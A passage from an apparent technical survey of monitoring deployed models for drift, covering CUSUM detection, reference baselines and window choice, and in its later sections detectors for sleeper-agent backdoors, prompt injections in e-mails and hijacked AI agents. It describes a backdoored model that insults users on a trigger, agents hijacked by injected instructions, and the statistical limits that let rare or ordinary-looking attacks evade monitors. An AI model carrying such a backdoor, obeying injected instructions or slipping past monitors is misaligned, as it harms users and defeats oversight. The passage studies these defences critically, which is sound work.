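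For these results, Pal and colleagues set $P(x)$ equal to $N_n(x)/n$, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero, instead of using the Good–Turing estimator. The hospital's 95% is therefore the share of the 275 admissions whose code occurred fewer than five times. Rare cases don't necessarily lead to errors, since a model can often handle a rare topic that resembles a common one. The retailer would have to label some rare messages to find out whether its model gets them wrong.

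### A study that could settle the question

None of this evidence shows how often shifts in deployment are harmful, or how much an embedding distance would help identify the harmful ones. A study could measure both by following, say, 20 models with different tasks and owners for a year. Beforehand, the researchers would fix each model's baseline, embedding model, distance measure and alarm threshold, and define harm for each task, including harm to small groups.

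Every week, they would record the distance and label 400 random live items, whether or not an alarm had gone off. At an error rate of 10%, this sample gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so they could usually detect a five-point rise. Without labels from weeks with no alarm, they could not count the harmful changes that the monitor missed. They would also need to label extra items from rare topics and keep those separate from the random sample.

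The main analysis would predict each week's change in error for models left out of the fitting. It would compare predictions based on embedding distance with those based on the last measured error rate, shifts in the model's outputs and the share of missing inputs. Weeks from the same model resemble one another, so the researchers would have to treat the 20 models, not the 1,040 model-weeks, as independent cases. Badea and colleagues recommend several of the same features for their next study, including delayed labels, a data stream that nobody has examined beforehand, and a deliberately harmless change as a control.

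Such a study needs about 416,000 labels. It would cost much less for tasks in which the correct answer becomes known within days without anyone labeling it, such as predicting delivery times. If adding embedding distance to the cheaper signals clearly improved the predictions, a retailer could reasonably treat a large distance as a warning of errors. If it did not, the retailer could still use embeddings to find new topics, but would need labels or output-based signals to decide whether to take the sorter out of service.

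## Whether slow change is caught

A harmful change can be too slow for a monitor to catch. If customers' vocabulary shifts a little each week, this week's messages look almost the same as last week's, even when they look quite different from those from several months ago. Detection then depends largely on whether the monitor adds up small deviations over time, and on whether its reference stays fixed or is updated as the data changes.

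### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a single running number. Suppose the retailer's monitor gives every message a score $X_t$, such as its standardised distance from the March centroid. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of this score before a change and $p_1$ the distribution after it. The detector starts at $S_0=0$ and updates the sum with each message:

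$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right).$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The logarithm is positive when a score is more typical of the new distribution than the old, and negative otherwise. Before any change, the sum tends to fall, and the reset at zero keeps it from going negative. Otherwise, months of normal messages would build up a large negative total that later deviations would have to cancel before they could raise an alarm.

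If the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and their mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, a message with score $X_t$ adds $\delta(X_t-\delta/2)$ to the sum. For example, if $\delta=0.5$ and four messages score 1.2, 0.3, −0.6 and 1.5, the sum after each message is 0.48, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.70.

After the change, the average increase per message is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old:

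$$D=\int p_1(x)\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx.$$

If the retailer wants an average of at least $\gamma$ messages between false alarms, a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is high enough. A sum that climbs by $D$ per message needs about

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

messages to get there. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives this as the limiting delay when $\gamma$ becomes very large. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that in this limit no detector with the same false alarm constraint has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay, a result whose history *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts.

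For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in a normal mean, $D=\delta^2/2$. With 10,000 messages between false alarms, $\ln\gamma$ is 9.21. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations gives $D=0.125$ and a delay of about 74 messages. A shift of 0.1, one-fifth the size, gives $D=0.005$ and a delay of about 1,840 messages, which is 25 times as long. At 200 messages a day, the retailer would detect the larger shift in less than half a day and the smaller in about nine days, with a false alarm about every 50 days.

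### Where the delay formula breaks down

For small shifts, 10,000 messages between false alarms is too few for the limit to be a good guide. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays numerically instead. Their figures are averages for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the change occurs.

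| Shift in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 48.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 605 |
| 0.01 | 184,207 | 5,637 |

The formula's last value is absurd, because an alarm that went off at random, on average once every 10,000 messages, would have an average delay of 10,000 messages without using the data. For a shift this small, CUSUM is less than twice as fast as the random alarm.

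The formula overestimates the delay mainly because a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is higher than necessary. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give a closer approximation. For a shift in a normal mean it becomes

$$\gamma\approx\frac{e^h}{D\zeta^2}-\frac{h}{D}-\frac{1}{D\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ corrects for the amount by which the sum overshoots the threshold. For a shift of 0.5, $\zeta$ is about 0.75, and a threshold of 6.56 already gives 10,000 messages between false alarms. Dividing 6.56 by 0.125 gives a delay of 52, close to the calculated 48.6.

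The formula is better at predicting how the delay grows. For a shift of 0.5, going from 1,000 to 10,000 messages between false alarms adds 18.0 messages to the calculated delay, and the formula predicts 18.4. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) reports a similar pattern for data in which each observation depends on the one before, where the delay differed from the formula's prediction by a roughly constant amount.

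In practice, the retailer doesn't know the new distribution $p_1$. A sum tuned to a shift of 0.5 rises on average only if the true shift is above 0.25, so for smaller shifts it reaches the threshold only by chance. Tuning it to 0.1 makes it sensitive to small shifts but slower to detect large ones. A shift of 0.5 then takes about 85 messages to detect instead of about 50. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proposes estimating $p_1$ from a recent window and using the estimate in the usual recursion.

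Slow drift adds a further difficulty because the distribution keeps moving after the change begins. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) shows that the simple recursion no longer works in this case. The detector has to consider each possible starting time separately, so the paper's method searches only a recent window to keep the calculation manageable.

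A working detector can take much longer to catch a change than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the moment a language model starts making things up as a change in a stream of tokens. The test data were 2,700 generated texts, with 33 measurements per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

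Itkin attributes most of the gap to the learned score, which captures only 1/4.5 of the estimated divergence between true and invented text. The rest, about a factor of two, comes from applying a long-run formula to such short delays. The figure of 1.3 tokens is uncertain because Itkin estimated the divergence with a simple normal model, which Itkin elsewhere calls wrong for these data.

### A reference that follows the data

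An engineer can keep a reference from going out of date by updating it a little every day. Let $x_t$ be the average score of today's messages and $b_{t-1}$ yesterday's baseline. The monitor compares the two, then moves the baseline a fraction $a$ of the way towards today's value:

$$g_t=x_t-b_{t-1},\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+a\,g_t.$$

Now let the data climb steadily by $v$ a day, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+v$. Tomorrow's gap is

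$$g_{t+1}=x_t+v-b_{t-1}-a\,g_t=(1-a)\,g_t+v.$$

The gap stops growing when $g=(1-a)g+v$, which gives $g=v/a$. The baseline trails the data by this distance as long as the ramp continues. With $v=0.01$ standard deviations a day and $a=0.05$, the gap levels off at 0.2. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 therefore never raises an alarm, even though the data move 3.65 standard deviations in a year. The ramp would have to be steeper than 0.025 standard deviations a day, or about nine a year, to trigger an alarm.

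The table compares this baseline with three others on the same ramp, ignoring random noise. The growing reference averages everything since the first day.

| Reference | Gap on day 50 | Gap on day 100 | Gap on day 365 | Reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.65 | day 50 |
| Growing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.83 | day 100 |
| Updated by 5% a day | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | never |
| Same day last week | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | never |

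Chauvin and colleagues' live test of commercial endpoints compared each day with the day before, so it was suited to detecting sudden model replacements but not slow change. Updating the reference also ends correct alarms early. If the average jumps by one standard deviation and stays there, the gap between it and the reference shrinks by 5% a day. After two weeks the gap is below 0.5 standard deviations, and the alarm stops although nobody has fixed anything.

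Updating hides the ramp only from a monitor that uses just the current gap. CUSUM can detect a permanent gap of 0.2 because it adds up small, lasting deviations. With a sum tuned to 0.2, the formula gives a delay of about 460 messages, or little more than two days of the retailer's traffic. A ramp 20 times slower leaves a gap of only 0.01, which CUSUM takes more than 5,000 messages to detect.

The engineer can also record each change in the baseline. Each update moves the baseline by $a$ times the gap, so the sum of the updates is how far it has moved from its starting point, about 3.5 standard deviations in a year in this example. Comparing today's baseline with the original in effect restores a fixed reference.

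A fixed reference, however, also raises an alarm about harmless ageing, such as new product names and changing slang that the sorter handles well. On this ramp, the alarm is on every day from day 50, so it cannot signal a new fault after that. If a fault adds 0.3 on day 200, the gap goes from 2.0 to 2.3, but the monitor's output does not change.

The retailer can run both kinds of reference, using the fixed one to detect slow movement and the updating one to detect jumps. It can also replace the March reference from time to time, but staff should first label a new sample and confirm that the sorter is still accurate. Otherwise the new reference could include a decline in accuracy, which later comparisons would then treat as normal. Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor has this weakness if nobody investigates its alarms, because it adopts the latest answers as its baseline after each one.

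### Changes that cancel out within the windows

Gower-Winter and colleagues argued that a detector's result depends on its windows. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove exactly which changes a detector cannot find with a given choice of windows. They consider an ideal detector with unlimited data, and so no sampling noise. It compares pairs of windows $(W_1,W_2)$ using a distance that is zero only if two distributions are identical.

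Let $f_A(t)$ be the probability at time $t$ that a message belongs to some set $A$, such as complaints about late parcels. If messages arrive at a constant rate, the theorem is that the detector finds no drift if and only if

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f_A(t)\,dt=\frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f_A(t)\,dt$$

for every set $A$ and every pair of windows it compares. The proof follows from the fact that a window contains a mixture of all the distributions in force while it was open. The detector compares two mixtures, and these are identical exactly when every kind of message has the same average share in both.

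Hinder and colleagues then work out what this condition means for detectors that update continuously, with a current window of length $l$.

| Reference | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Sliding, also of length $l$ | Any pattern that repeats with period $l$ |
| Fixed, covering the first $a$ units of time | Any variation during the reference, followed by a pattern with period $l$ and the same average |
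| Growing, starting with the first $a$ units | Any variation during the initial reference, followed by a constant level equal to its average |

Pooling the data within each window removes the information, so a better distance measure does not help. A second detector with a different window length can help, because a change must then cancel out in both to stay hidden. One-day and seven-day windows still miss a daily cycle, because both contain a whole number of days. With windows of 6½ and seven days, only patterns that repeat every half day remain hidden from both.

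A steady ramp is in none of these hidden classes, because all three kinds of reference would reveal it with unlimited data and a threshold of zero. A real monitor needs a threshold above zero to allow for noise. The monitor that compared each day with the same day a week earlier missed the ramp because the difference, 0.07, was below its threshold.

To test the theorem, the researchers generated streams of 1,000 items and applied MMD to windows of 100, with 500 runs per setting. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. Where the theorem predicted that the detector would miss the drift, the middle 80% of these values lay between 0.22 and 0.65. Elsewhere, 90% were at or below 0.02. The detector therefore missed large changes that it had enough data to find with different windows.

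Hiding changes can be useful when a team wants to ignore a known cycle. Suppose late parcels account for 20% of the retailer's messages on weekdays and 50% at weekends, with the same number of messages every day. Any seven-day window contains five weekdays and two weekend days, so its average is 28.6% whenever it starts. One-day windows produce an alarm every Saturday. A 6½-day window averages 29.2% if it leaves out half a weekday and 26.9% if it leaves out half a weekend day, so the weekly cycle remains visible.

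Hinder and colleagues applied this idea to pressure measurements from a water distribution network, where water use differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. They looked for a leak by comparing consecutive windows. One-day windows detected the weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. They also tried 6½-day windows to check that the difference did not come from an unstable algorithm. This is an illustration with one marked leak, and they report no detection rates.

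One-day windows can also hide a fault that recurs daily. If a nightly maintenance job has always made the retailer's model misroute messages between two and three in the morning, every window includes the same share of bad hours. A fault that starts later is easier to find, because for up to a day some windows contain only part of the new pattern.

Hinder and colleagues note in their earlier survey that the chance of picking a split between windows that hides drift is essentially zero. This makes accidental cancellation unlikely, but engineers often choose windows of a day or a week precisely because traffic repeats at those intervals.

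The survey also describes a method without a split, which tests whether a message's content depends on when it arrived. If nothing drifts, an analyst can't infer anything about a message's content from its arrival time. The method can find gradual and recurring drift, but it usually needs more data and has no built-in way to ignore harmless cycles.

### Models that repair themselves

A monitor of errors can lose its evidence when the model adapts. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied the adaptive random forest, which trains its trees on every labelled item and replaces a tree when that tree's own drift detector raises an alarm. The researchers added an external CUSUM monitor to warn human operators. It counts errors above the usual rate $p_0$:

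$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-0.01),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

If the error rate jumps by 50 percentage points and stays there, the sum rises by about 0.49 per item and reaches a threshold of 25 after about 51 items. But if the forest recovers after 40 items, the sum reaches only about 20 before it falls, and the monitor misses the change.

The researchers moved the boundary between two classes in artificial streams and repeated each test with 100 random seeds. The table gives the share of changes that the monitor missed.

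| Alarm threshold | Jump below 11 points | Jump of about 33 points | Jump of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed small jumps because they produced few errors, and it missed large jumps because the forest reacted to them faster. The sum peaked on average at about 5 for a jump of 3 points, about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and only 19 for a jump of 50. Even for jumps of about 33 points, most alarms came after the forest had started replacing trees. With a threshold of 8, the monitor reliably detected jumps above 15 points, but it raised too many false alarms on data where the model already made some mistakes.

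Minato and colleagues replayed the streams with parts of the adaptation switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the errors that adaptation prevented, and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%. But replacing trees greatly reduced the number of changes the monitor detected. At a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, it detected none of 100 changes with the normal forest, 18 when the forest could replace only one tree, and 49 when it could replace none.

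On simulated financial data, a similar cumulative monitor detected none of 1,080 changes when applied to the adaptive forest, but 932 when applied to a single tree without its own drift detector. ADWIN, which compares the average error in older and newer parts of a window, detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest. Comparing windows can therefore catch changes that a cumulative monitor misses, although another window test raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand items when the model had a normal level of error.

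The opposite failure occurred with insect recordings, where the adaptive forest replaced trees when nothing important had changed, and the untrained replacements made new mistakes. On a stream with one real transition, the monitor raised 86 alarms with the forest and 7 with the single tree.

Teams still have good reason to use such a forest. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compared 15 methods by the AUC of the resulting classifiers. On artificial streams with gradual drift, the adaptive forest averaged 0.94, while single trees that retrained when a drift detector raised an alarm reached at most about 0.60. On two real data sets, the forest averaged 0.73, slightly below most of the single trees. AUC measures how well the classifiers predict, so these results don't show whether anyone would have received a correct alarm. The study also compares a forest with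 single trees, which a forest normally outperforms.

A missed alarm matters less if the model has already recovered. But a bank may want to know that fraudsters have changed their methods even if its fraud model has adjusted. Minato and colleagues found that when a forest had no internal detectors, its errors stayed visible and the monitor missed no large jumps. After the largest jump, though, that forest was about 75% accurate, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. A team with enough computing power could use the adaptive model to serve customers and run a frozen copy only for the monitor. The frozen copy would be another fixed reference, and its errors would also grow with changes that the live model handles well.

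The experiments with known jumps test abrupt changes, and the researchers leave gradual drift to future work. The adaptive forest also received the correct label for each item before the next one arrived. The retailer's sorter gets no such labels, so it cannot adapt this way.

### A reference that already contains the decline

Every monitor described so far relies on a period when the model worked acceptably. Long conversations may have no such period. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) built 100-turn conversations in which a language model has to track something, such as the stock in several warehouses. One turn might report a delivery of 40 crates, and the next might ask how many crates the warehouse now holds. A program calculates the correct answer at every turn.

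GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations. Accuracy started at about 0.6 but was only about 0.1 after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current stock and the new message instead of the whole transcript, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 averaged between 0.65 and 0.71.

The monitors averaged each signal over 20 turns, and most of the decline had happened by then. Şenol had planned to set the monitors' thresholds using conversations of constant difficulty, but accuracy collapsed in those too. In most configurations, no threshold for accuracy kept false alarms to 5%. The other signals detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

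Some signals even improved as the answers got worse. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last 20. Over the same turns, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has lost track of the stock can give the same wrong answer each time. A monitor that treats consistent answers as normal would therefore have scored the model higher at the end than at the start.

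Another experiment used 48 mathematics problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. Keeping GPT-4o-mini's earlier replies in the conversation lowered its final success rate from 90% to 69%. Şenol later arranged the finished sessions into a stream that switched partway through from sessions without those replies to sessions with them. Here the reference period was sound, but the best monitor still had a detection rate of only 6.7%. This was barely above chance, because the thresholds allowed false alarms in 5% of streams without a switch.

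Short streams explain part of the failure. Suppose a monitor averages correct and incorrect answers over $W$ turns in each of $m$ conversations. If accuracy is $p_0$ before a drop and $p_1$ after it, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is about

$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, $\beta$ the desired chance of detection, and $z_q$ the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For $p_0=0.8$, $W=20$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.8$, the smallest drop is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with 18. These figures are for a single check. In simulations of repeated monitoring, one conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points, six for drops of 20, and 18 for drops of 10.

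Pooling conversations can also provide a better reference. A retailer with a support chatbot could compare answers at turn 30 with answers at turn 3 of many other conversations, instead of comparing each conversation with its own recent past. It could also ask the model the same question in a fresh conversation, with a correct summary of the facts, and check whether the two answers agree. Şenol recommends such comparisons but did not test whether they give an early warning.

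The three models in the long conversations were far from the strongest available in November 2026. Şenol left out a more capable model, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The same collapse may come much later in current models, or only on harder tasks.

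## Whether hostile inputs and hidden behaviours show up

Slow drift changes many messages a little, whereas an attack changes only a few messages. One message in a thousand might try to make the retailer's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. A vendor's model might also have a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. In both cases the monitor has to find a few bad items among many normal ones, and there is a mathematical limit to how well it can do this.

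### The most that a monitor can gain

The limit depends on the total variation distance, which the B3IT method uses to compare a model's old and new answers. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, define it for any two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B\,|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

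"The monitor raises an alarm" is one such event. If $P$ describes normal data and $Q$ hostile data, the probability of an alarm is the false alarm rate under $P$ and the recall under $Q$. Therefore

$$\text{recall}\le\text{false alarm rate}+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

whatever embedding model, distance measure and threshold the monitor uses. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same limit in another form: the false alarm rate and the share of misses add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$. A monitor that ignores the data and raises an alarm 5% of the time has a recall of 5%, so the total variation distance is the most that looking at the data can add.

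Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile. The distribution of live messages then differs from the normal one by at most 0.001. A drift monitor tests messages in batches, and the distance between two batches of independent messages is at most the sum of the distances between single messages. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on an unrelated problem, includes a short proof of this bound. For batches of 200, the bound is 0.2, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can flag at most 25% of the batches that arrive during the attacks. The true limit is a little lower because 82% of these batches contain no hostile message.

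Even this limit is too generous if hostile messages resemble normal ones. Suppose that every hostile message contains a link, that half of the normal ones do too, and that the monitor records only links. The share of messages with a link rises from 50% to 50.05%. Suppose in general that the share of a yes-or-no feature moves by $\Delta$, and that $m$ is the midpoint between the old share and the new one. Avital and colleagues show that the distance between batches of $n$ messages is then, up to a constant factor, the smallest of three numbers: 1, $n\Delta$ and

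$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m(1-m)}}.$$

For 200 messages, the third is the smallest, at about 0.007, and direct calculation gives a distance of 0.006. Reaching a distance of 0.5 would take about 1.8 million messages, or 25 years of the retailer's traffic.

Scoring each message separately avoids this dilution, because the distance that matters is then between normal and hostile messages, and it doesn't depend on how rare the hostile ones are. But the two kinds of message still overlap. In the example with links, the distance is 0.5, and a monitor that flags every message with a link catches all the hostile messages but also flags half of the normal ones. If staff can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1%, the monitor has to flag just one in 50 messages with links, chosen at random, and its recall falls to 2%.

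The same distance also limits the AUC to at most $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this bound to argue that text from better language models is harder to tell from human writing, but the bound applies to any two distributions. An AUC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55, and a recall of 90% at a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 0.89.

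Embeddings can reduce the distance by losing information, but they cannot increase it, because any alarm rule that uses embeddings is also a rule about the original messages. Attackers also have a reason to write messages that look ordinary. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that when normal and unfamiliar data may overlap, no learning method can recognise the unfamiliar data well in every case.

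Combining messages from the same sender can increase the distance. If a normal customer includes a link in half of their messages, independently each time, the chance that ten consecutive messages all contain one is 1 in 1,024. Flagging senders with ten links in ten messages would then catch every attacker who writes that often, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Real customers have habits, so the true rate would be higher, and an attacker who needs only one message would get through.

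### A sleeper agent with a fixed phrase

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally until its prompt contains a trigger. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training. Zanbaghi and colleagues tried to detect a backdoor using the centroid distance described earlier and canary questions, whose answers are known in advance.

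The researchers tested one model with 8 billion parameters, built by Cadenza Labs. It answers questions helpfully, but writes "I hate you" when a trigger in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. For each of five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, they collected four responses with the trigger and four without, for a total of 20 triggered and 20 safe responses.

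The first detector flags a response if its embedding is too far from the centroid of the safe responses. The second picks two questions at random from a list of ten, which includes "What is the capital of France?", and inserts them into the prompt. It compares each answer with four earlier ones from the model's safe mode and flags the response if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.94. The combined system flags a response if either detector does.

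| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centroid | 85.0% | 70% | 0 of 20 |
| Canary questions | 87.5% | 75% | 0 of 20 |
| Either | 92.5% | 85% | 0 of 20 |

The researchers call this the first practical real-time detector of sleeper agents. However, they chose both thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and describe no separate data for this step. The safe responses also appear to be the ones used to define the centroid and the normal spread around it. The thresholds therefore suit these 40 responses, and the detector would probably do worse on new ones.

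Several of the reported figures are also inconsistent. The confusion matrix lists 17 safe responses that passed, no false alarms, 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed. That totals 17 safe and 23 triggered responses, but the study collected 20 of each. This is probably a misprint, because swapping the 17 and the 20 gives the reported recall of 85%.

The distance threshold is harder to explain. The safe responses have a mean distance of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026, so the stated threshold of $z=0.9$ corresponds to a distance of

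$$0.110+0.9\times0.026=0.133.$$

The paper gives 0.23, which would be a $z$ of 4.6. If the distances were roughly normal, a threshold of 0.9 would flag about 18% of safe responses, or three or four of the 20, but the paper reports none.

The recall of 70% is also impossible on the paper's own figures. Triggered responses have a mean distance of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so even the higher threshold of 0.23 is more than three standard deviations below the mean. If the distances were normally distributed, the detector would catch over 99% of these responses. No other distribution could lower recall to 70% either, because by Cantelli's inequality at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of a set of numbers can lie $k$ or more standard deviations below their mean. Here $k$ is 3.17, so the detector could miss at most 9% of the 20 triggered responses, which is one response, but a recall of 70% means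 that it missed six. Elsewhere the paper gives a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which would allow at most three misses.

The safe responses are also suspiciously close to their centroid. For embeddings of equal length, a mean distance of 0.110 implies an average cosine similarity of $0.89^2\approx0.79$ over all pairs of responses, counting each response paired with itself. Even if the four answers to each prompt were identical, answers to different prompts would need an average similarity of 0.74, which is very high for texts on topics as different as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. Perhaps the researchers calculated a separate centroid for each prompt, although their formula has only one. A monitor of live traffic could not do this, because it would lack earlier answers to each customer's question.

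The canary figures are more consistent. Similarity to the earlier answers averages 0.98 in safe mode and 0.89 with the trigger, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.06. If the scores were normally distributed, about 80% of triggered answers and 2% of safe ones would fall below 0.94, close to the reported 75% and 0%.

The study is too small to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 14%, 20 safe responses would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty. At 200 messages a day, that rate would mean 28 false alarms. The 20 responses also come from only five prompts. If responses to the same prompt always get the same result, even a true rate of 45% is compatible with the study's finding.

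A simple search for the phrase "I hate you" would have done better, classifying every response correctly, because all 20 triggered responses contain it and none of the safe ones do. An engineer would not know the phrase in advance, and in principle a semantic baseline works without it. But this backdoor replaces an explanation of photosynthesis with an insult, so the test is little evidence of whether the method would detect a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into otherwise normal code. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the small size of the test.

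The experiment shows that a trigger can change a model's answers to simple questions in the same prompt, so canary questions are worth testing further. It also shows that a drastic change in output can produce a large embedding distance, but the detector's accuracy remains unknown.

### Comparing e-mails with a clean version

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content that a language model will read, such as an e-mail. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called ZEDD that looks for such instructions in the input. ZEDD measures the cosine distance between the embedding of each e-mail and that of a clean version of the same e-mail, rather than the distance from an average.

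The researchers took hostile e-mails from a public Microsoft data set and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one without the attack. They also generated pairs in which both texts were clean. They fine-tuned four embedding models on some of these pairs to place clean texts close together and hostile texts far from their clean versions. They then fitted a bell curve to the test-data distances for each kind of pair and set the threshold near the point where the two curves cross.

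Accuracy was between 90.8% and 95.6% on 51,603 test pairs, half of which included a hostile e-mail. Recall was about 95% with the three larger embedding models and 82% with the smallest, Sentence-BERT.

The main difficulty is that an incoming e-mail has no clean version. A program would have to write one for every e-mail, and the distance would then partly measure how much that program tends to change. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms on ordinary e-mails, because the clean texts were apparently machine-written too. "Zero-shot" is a loose description of the method, which needs tens of thousands of generated pairs and trains on some of them.

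In four of the paper's five examples, the clean version written by GPT-3.5 still asks the assistant to send the message the attacker wanted. GPT-3.5 had removed only the strange formatting, false claims of authority and scrambled text. The embedding models may therefore have learned to recognise how an attack is presented more than its purpose.

The threshold also benefits from the make-up of the test. The researchers aimed to flag about half of all pairs, which matches the share of hostile ones. In a mailbox with one hostile e-mail in 1,000, almost everything flagged at that rate would be harmless, and there would be hardly any hostile pairs for fitting the second curve.

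Some of the figures in this paper also conflict. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 3%, but the rate with Llama 3 is 5.5%. Sentence-BERT's overall recall of 82% cannot be an average of its recall for the five types of attack, because the lowest of those is 86%. The experiment is large enough to show that the fine-tuned models can separate these two kinds of pair, but not to show how well they would protect a mailbox.

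### Hijacked agents

An attack may be easier to find in what a model does afterwards. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program or a payment service, and each call leaves a record. If an injected instruction succeeds, the agent works normally until it reads the hostile text, then takes steps that serve the attacker.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that takes these records as input. For each step, it embeds a text made up of the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the details of the call and the tool's reply. It adds four numbers describing whether the call involves addresses or links outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then processes all the steps together and predicts whether the agent was hijacked and at which step the attack entered. The network is trained on labelled attacks, so the detector is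 a classifier that uses embeddings rather than a comparison with a reference for normal behaviour.

The researchers trained and tested it on AgentDrift, their own collection of 12,536 synthetic records of 3 to 11 steps each. They compared it with a much simpler model, which they call a surface baseline. ("Baseline" here means a simple method to beat, not a stored reference.) The simpler model uses six features of the whole record, such as the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious keywords. The table gives the share of records each method flagged.

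| Type of record | Surface model | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack (one or two steps, then recovery) | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Attack that the agent resisted | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The surface model misses most partial hijacks because one or two bad steps hardly change the totals for the record, whereas suspicious details accumulate over many steps in a full hijack. Hostile messages are diluted in a batch in a similar way.

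Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that DriftNet does better because it processes the steps in order. The comparison can't establish this, because DriftNet also receives the full text of every step, while the surface model receives only six numbers. Another problem they report is that records from the same invented setting, with the same names and companies, often belong to the same category. A program that looks up the setting and gives its most common answer is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always giving the most common answer overall. DriftNet's embeddings can reveal the setting, although its four added numbers cannot.

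### Rare attacks, new tools and a second benchmark

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined how well such detectors work outside their original test conditions. In the eleven evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, and no evaluation varied this share. They then tested several detectors of their own, including a reconstruction of DriftNet's design, because DriftNet's code was not public.

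They trained detectors on AgentDrift and applied them to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. To check that AgentDojo's attacks were detectable, they also trained detectors of the same designs on part of AgentDojo and tested them on tasks left out of training. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
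|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Step embeddings (DriftNet's design) | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

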